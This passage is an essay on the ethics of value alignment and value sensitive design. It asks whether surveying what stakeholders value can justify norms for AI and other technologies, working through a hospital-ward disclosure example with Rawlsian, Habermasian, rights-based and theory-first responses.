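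A weaker premise is easier to accept, that people valuing something is a reason to take it into account. They have to live under the norm, and they usually know more about their own lives than a designer does. But this premise supports only the conclusion that there is some reason to adopt the norm.

### Deriving an "ought" from what people value

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that "values" can mean either what people find desirable or principles that are ethically justified. Observation can show what people find desirable, but it cannot show on its own which principles are justified. Kim and colleagues use the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the attempt to infer what is right solely from a description of the world. The philosopher G. E. Moore coined the term for a slightly different mistake, defining "good" as some natural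 property such as pleasure. The distinction between "is" and "ought" goes back to David Hume.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson consider the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences and values, and reject it as "unacceptable on its face" because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. In a later paper, *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), they concede that such a premise would close the logical gap between what people value and what machines ought to do, but someone would then have to justify it.

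Kim and colleagues give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that it might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street. The wheelchair behaved well because the pedestrians it watched did, so the good result depended on whom the researchers chose to observe.

Another example is the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers about whom a driverless car should save in a crash. Researchers used the answers to estimate how strongly people in each region prefer, for example, saving a young person over an old one. If a culture valued members of a minority less, the same method would build that prejudice into its cars. Designers can leave race out of the scenarios, but this is an ethical choice too, and it leaves the preferences about age and sex unexamined.

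In *What Values in Design?*, Manders-Huits (2010) makes a similar complaint about value sensitive design. Friedman and colleagues accept that facts alone do not entail values, but add that values depend on the interests and desires of people within a culture. In the version of the article in the thesis *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology*, Manders-Huits replies that this is a sociological account of values, not an ethical one, and that designers who take stakeholders' views as their moral starting point cannot separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims".

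Manders-Huits gives the example of a system that advises patients with aneurysms without showing how it reaches its conclusions. Suppose a study finds that many of the people affected by the system fear for their autonomy. The designers still don't know whether these people understand the system, whether they all mean the same thing by autonomy, or how much weight autonomy should get against the system's benefits. Manders-Huits therefore wants stakeholders to discuss these questions instead of only answering surveys. She also argues that design teams should state which ethical theory they use, and could include a "values advocate" who questions their choices.

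Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, add that even if every culture held a value, that would not show that people should hold it. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, value sensitive design was vaguely permissive about universal values in the early 2000s, later held with certainty that some values are universal, and more recently has had no definitive answer. Value sensitive design still commits to no ethical theory, on the grounds that people disagree too much about morality.

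This reason is somewhat persuasive, because a theory that designers pick could be as arbitrary as a stakeholder's wishes. But designers who avoid choosing a theory still make moral choices when they decide whose values to collect and what to do when those values conflict.

Separating moral values from other values is also hard. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some authors count morning tea and a walk in the woods as values, and proposes that moral values are those that override others. This test would exclude tea but not prejudice, because people who want to keep a minority out may think that aim overrides everything else. If the test is instead which values *ought* to override others, designers need an ethical argument before they can apply it.

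### When the values themselves are the problem

Some people lower their expectations to match what they can get, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. The political theorist Jon Elster compared such people to the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen's explanation is that the widows had come to expect less, not that they were healthier.

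Long-stay patients might likewise tell a hospital that they hardly care about having a say in transfers, because they have never had one. A norm based on their stated values would continue to deny them a say. But designers also take a risk when they dismiss what people say about their own lives. People with disabilities often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect, and the outsiders may be wrong. The hospital could give the patients a say for a few months and then ask them again how much they care about it.

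Other stakeholders, such as newborn babies, future patients and the laying hens in van de Poel's example, cannot state any values. Under the argument, their interests count only if someone else happens to value those interests. A relative can speak for a baby, but has to judge what is good for the baby because the baby has no values to report.

A majority can also favour a rule that harms a few people. Suppose a ward considers showing patients' psychiatric diagnoses to everyone who works there, including cleaners and porters. Of 100 stakeholders, 95 feel safer under this rule and score it 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The other five are patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. Staff become wary of them and take their physical symptoms less seriously, so they score it −1. The total is

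95 × 0.3 − 5 × 1 = 23.5

Having no rule scores 0, so the ward would adopt the rule. The scale makes the problem worse because the five can subtract at most 5 points, however badly the rule hurts them.

### Can a fair procedure justify the rule?

Agreement may have more moral weight if people reach it on fair terms. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that AI systems should align with the principles that fair processes produce, because a system must be justifiable to the people it affects, and in a pluralistic society those people have different beliefs about value. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* proposes a procedural ethics for technology design that draws on people's capabilities, what they are actually able to do and be.

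Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He meant this for a society's basic institutions, but one can adapt it to rules on a ward. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 stakeholders has an expected benefit of 0.235 from the diagnosis rule. A person who maximises expected benefit, as the economist John Harsanyi recommended, would accept the rule. Rawls thought people should compare the worst positions instead. The worst position is −1 with the rule and 0 without it, so someone following Rawls would reject the rule. The verdict therefore depends on how people should treat risk when they do not know who they will be.

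For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion. The five patients have good reason to refuse the rule, so it is not valid. In a discussion, participants might also learn that a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous, which a survey of values would not show. But if any refusal could defeat a norm, a surgeon could block a rule about washing hands. Someone has to judge which refusals are reasonable, and the participants may disagree about that too.

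Real committees also vote, so the five patients could get a full hearing and still lose. Rawls distinguished fair gambling, where any result of fair bets is fair, from a criminal trial, where a fair procedure can still convict an innocent person. The ward's decision is more like the trial, because we can recognise the harm to the five without knowing how the committee voted. The fair hearing may give the patients a reason to comply for now and a way to reopen the question, but it does not show that the majority was right.

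The procedural approach also rests on the moral premise that everyone affected has an equal claim to a justification. This premise is better than the one it replaces because it gives the five patients standing to object, but no survey of the ward could establish it.

### Rights as fixed limits

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which protect individuals even when a policy would benefit the community as a whole. In the program of Serramia and colleagues, this would be an extra constraint:

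*x*ᵢ = 0 for every norm *i* that violates a right

If patients have a right to confidentiality, the program would not select the diagnosis rule, whatever its score. A legislature could also apply this limit earlier, when it lists the candidate norms.

Dworkin also objected to counting people's preferences about how others should fare. Suppose that 0.25 of the majority's 0.3 comes from a wish to see psychiatric patients treated differently, and 0.05 from being safer. If we leave out the first part, the total is 95 × 0.05 − 5 × 1 = −0.25, and the rule loses. In practice, the two parts would be hard to separate, because people may describe their prejudice as a concern for safety.

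Rights protect the five patients most reliably, but someone still has to specify them. Confidentiality usually allows the staff who treat a patient to see the diagnosis. It is less clear whether a porter who moves the patient alone at night may see it too, and the porter has a right to a safe workplace. Rights also leave many decisions open. A ward that wakes the same few patients at five every morning for everyone else's convenience may violate no right but still treat them unfairly.

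The list of rights needs a source as well. If a simple majority can change the list, it can remove any right that prevents it from doing what it wants. This is why many constitutions make rights difficult to amend. A right that nobody can amend protects the five better but is harder to correct if its writers made a mistake.

### Choosing a moral theory in advance

Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability, and says designers should scrutinise whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable. Designers need a standard for this. Jacobs and Huldtgren consider general principles such as "maximise utility" too abstract to settle practical cases. Designers could instead compare each case with a familiar one, but they would still need a principle to decide which similarities matter. Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend mid-level principles,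 such as the four from medical ethics that the Barcelona hospital uses. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with an equally strong or stronger one.

Such a theory should explain what morality is for, give reasons for putting one value before another, and be simple enough for people without training in ethics. One advantage is that people with different fundamental theories can often agree at this level. For example, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant may both accept respect for autonomy in medical research. Jacobs and Huldtgren also suggest the capability approach, which *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* applies to design. This approach suits people with adaptive preferences because it focuses on what they can do rather than whether they are content.

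On the ward, autonomy and avoiding harm count against the diagnosis rule, while protecting staff and other patients counts in its favour. A narrower rule, which warns staff about patients who have threatened someone, might satisfy all three. Without such a rule, people could still disagree about the diagnosis rule. A utilitarian with an accurate measure of welfare would reject it only if each of the five lost more than 19 times what each of the others gained. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose a few people for the comfort of the rest would reject it even if the five lost less than that.

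Jacobs and Huldtgren would let practitioners choose their own theory. This weakens their proposal, since a hospital that wanted the diagnosis rule could choose a theory that permits it. This would be harder if the hospital had to announce and justify its theory before collecting anyone's values.

Kim and colleagues give observed values a more limited role. They start from independently justified principles about generalisation, utility and autonomy, and use them to derive a "test proposition" that must be true for an action to be ethical. Data about people's beliefs and values help show whether it is true. For instance, if a principle forbids disclosing a diagnosis without the patient's consent, the test proposition for the ward's rule is that the five patients consent. The ward can ask them, and the other 95 cannot consent on their behalf. This avoids deriving an "ought" from a survey, but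 anyone who rejects the principle will also reject the verdict. Kim and colleagues do not try to defend their principles in detail.

### Does the theory affect which values people find?

A moral theory can also influence which values people notice in the first place. Bednar and Spiekermann, in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, asked 71 master's students in information systems to identify the values at stake in a technology. Twenty-four of them examined a smart teddy bear and 12 an app for bicycle couriers, both fictitious. The other 35 worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform. After about six hours of teaching, they all applied three theories in the same order:

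| | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the students looked for | Consequences for everyone affected | Effects on people's character | Effects on personal maxims they would want as universal laws |
| Ideas about values or virtues | 583 | 386 | 295 |
| Different values and virtues | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| Most common kind of idea | Instrumental values, such as ease of use (47.3%) | Virtues, such as honesty (66.3%) | Intrinsic values, such as equality (56.9%) |

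Utilitarianism produced the most ideas, but many were familiar, such as health and privacy. Virtue ethics produced 44 of the 47 virtues on the final list, including courage, which a child might lose by always having a digital companion. Deontology led some students to mention freedom and equality, which seldom came up in the other analyses. It also led many to repeat themselves, and over half mentioned privacy for each of the three technologies.

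Even together, the theories left gaps. About half the ideas concerned individual well-being, and about a tenth were purely social values. The students found only one environmental value, a greener city if couriers used bicycles instead of cars.

The study had no group that worked without a theory, so it does not show that theories help more than asking people to think about values. The questions also partly determined the answers, since students asked about character named virtues. Deontology may have produced the fewest ideas because it came last, although a pilot study that gave different theories to different people found the same ranking. The students also imagined how others would be affected instead of asking them.

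Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that designers should combine theories because the theories offer different perspectives rather than compete. This is good advice for listing values, since a team can keep everything it finds, but it is less helpful for making a decision. If two theories disagree about the diagnosis rule, the ward cannot both adopt and reject it. Finding a value also does not establish how much it should count. A third of the students who examined the teddy bear listed productivity or profit, but this does not settle how much profit could justify recording what a child says.

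### Giving advice without claiming to justify

Researchers can also do without the missing premise by claiming less for their methods. Kim and colleagues accept that modelling people's preferences involves no fallacy if everyone treats the model as a summary of those preferences. On this view, the ward's survey shows only that 95 people mildly favour the diagnosis rule and five strongly oppose it. Whoever runs the ward still has to decide, and give reasons beyond these numbers.

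The modest view is the easiest to defend, and it fits most of the research better than the stronger claim does. But even if the summary reports the five patients' scores separately, this view doesn't protect them from a manager who reads the full results and adopts the rule anyway.

The distinction between what people prefer and what is right is also hard to maintain once software acts on those preferences. Kim and colleagues discuss a system by Noothigattu and colleagues that combines people's answers to driverless-car dilemmas. Its designers say only that it makes "credible" decisions, which need not be ethical. Yet if a car acts on the combined answers and nobody reviews them, its makers are treating a summary of preferences as sufficient grounds for deciding who gets hurt.

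### Is this moral relativism?

Chopra and Singh define a system as ethical or unethical relative to a given set of values. Moral relativism claims that no set of values is more correct than any other. The definition does not imply this, just as calling a contract valid under French law does not imply that all legal systems are equally good. But the word "ethical" makes it easy to confuse the definition with relativism. If the outcomes of a slave-owning society matched the slave owners' values, the society would be ethical by those values, but this would not justify slavery.

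Friedman and Kahn hold a middle position, in which some values are universal but take different forms in different cultures. Manders-Huits objects that every culture can endorse human dignity, yet one may take it to require equal treatment while another uses it to justify giving women a lower status than men. Friedman and Kahn could reply that some understandings of dignity are better than others, but they would then need the kind of ethical argument that Manders-Huits finds missing.

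If relativism were true, people in one system could say that another system's outcomes conflict with their own values, but not that the other system is mistaken. A relativist also has no general objection to a society that values imposing its norms on its neighbours, although some people find relativism attractive because it seems to encourage tolerance. And if "right" meant "right by the ward's values", being outnumbered would be enough to make the five patients wrong to oppose the diagnosis rule.

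Critics of another system can also ask whose values went into the evaluation. In the slave-owning society, including enslaved people among the stakeholders would probably change the verdict, unless they had adapted to their condition as Sen's widows had. But this criticism also depends on a moral principle that the slave owners would have rejected, namely that everyone a system affects should count.
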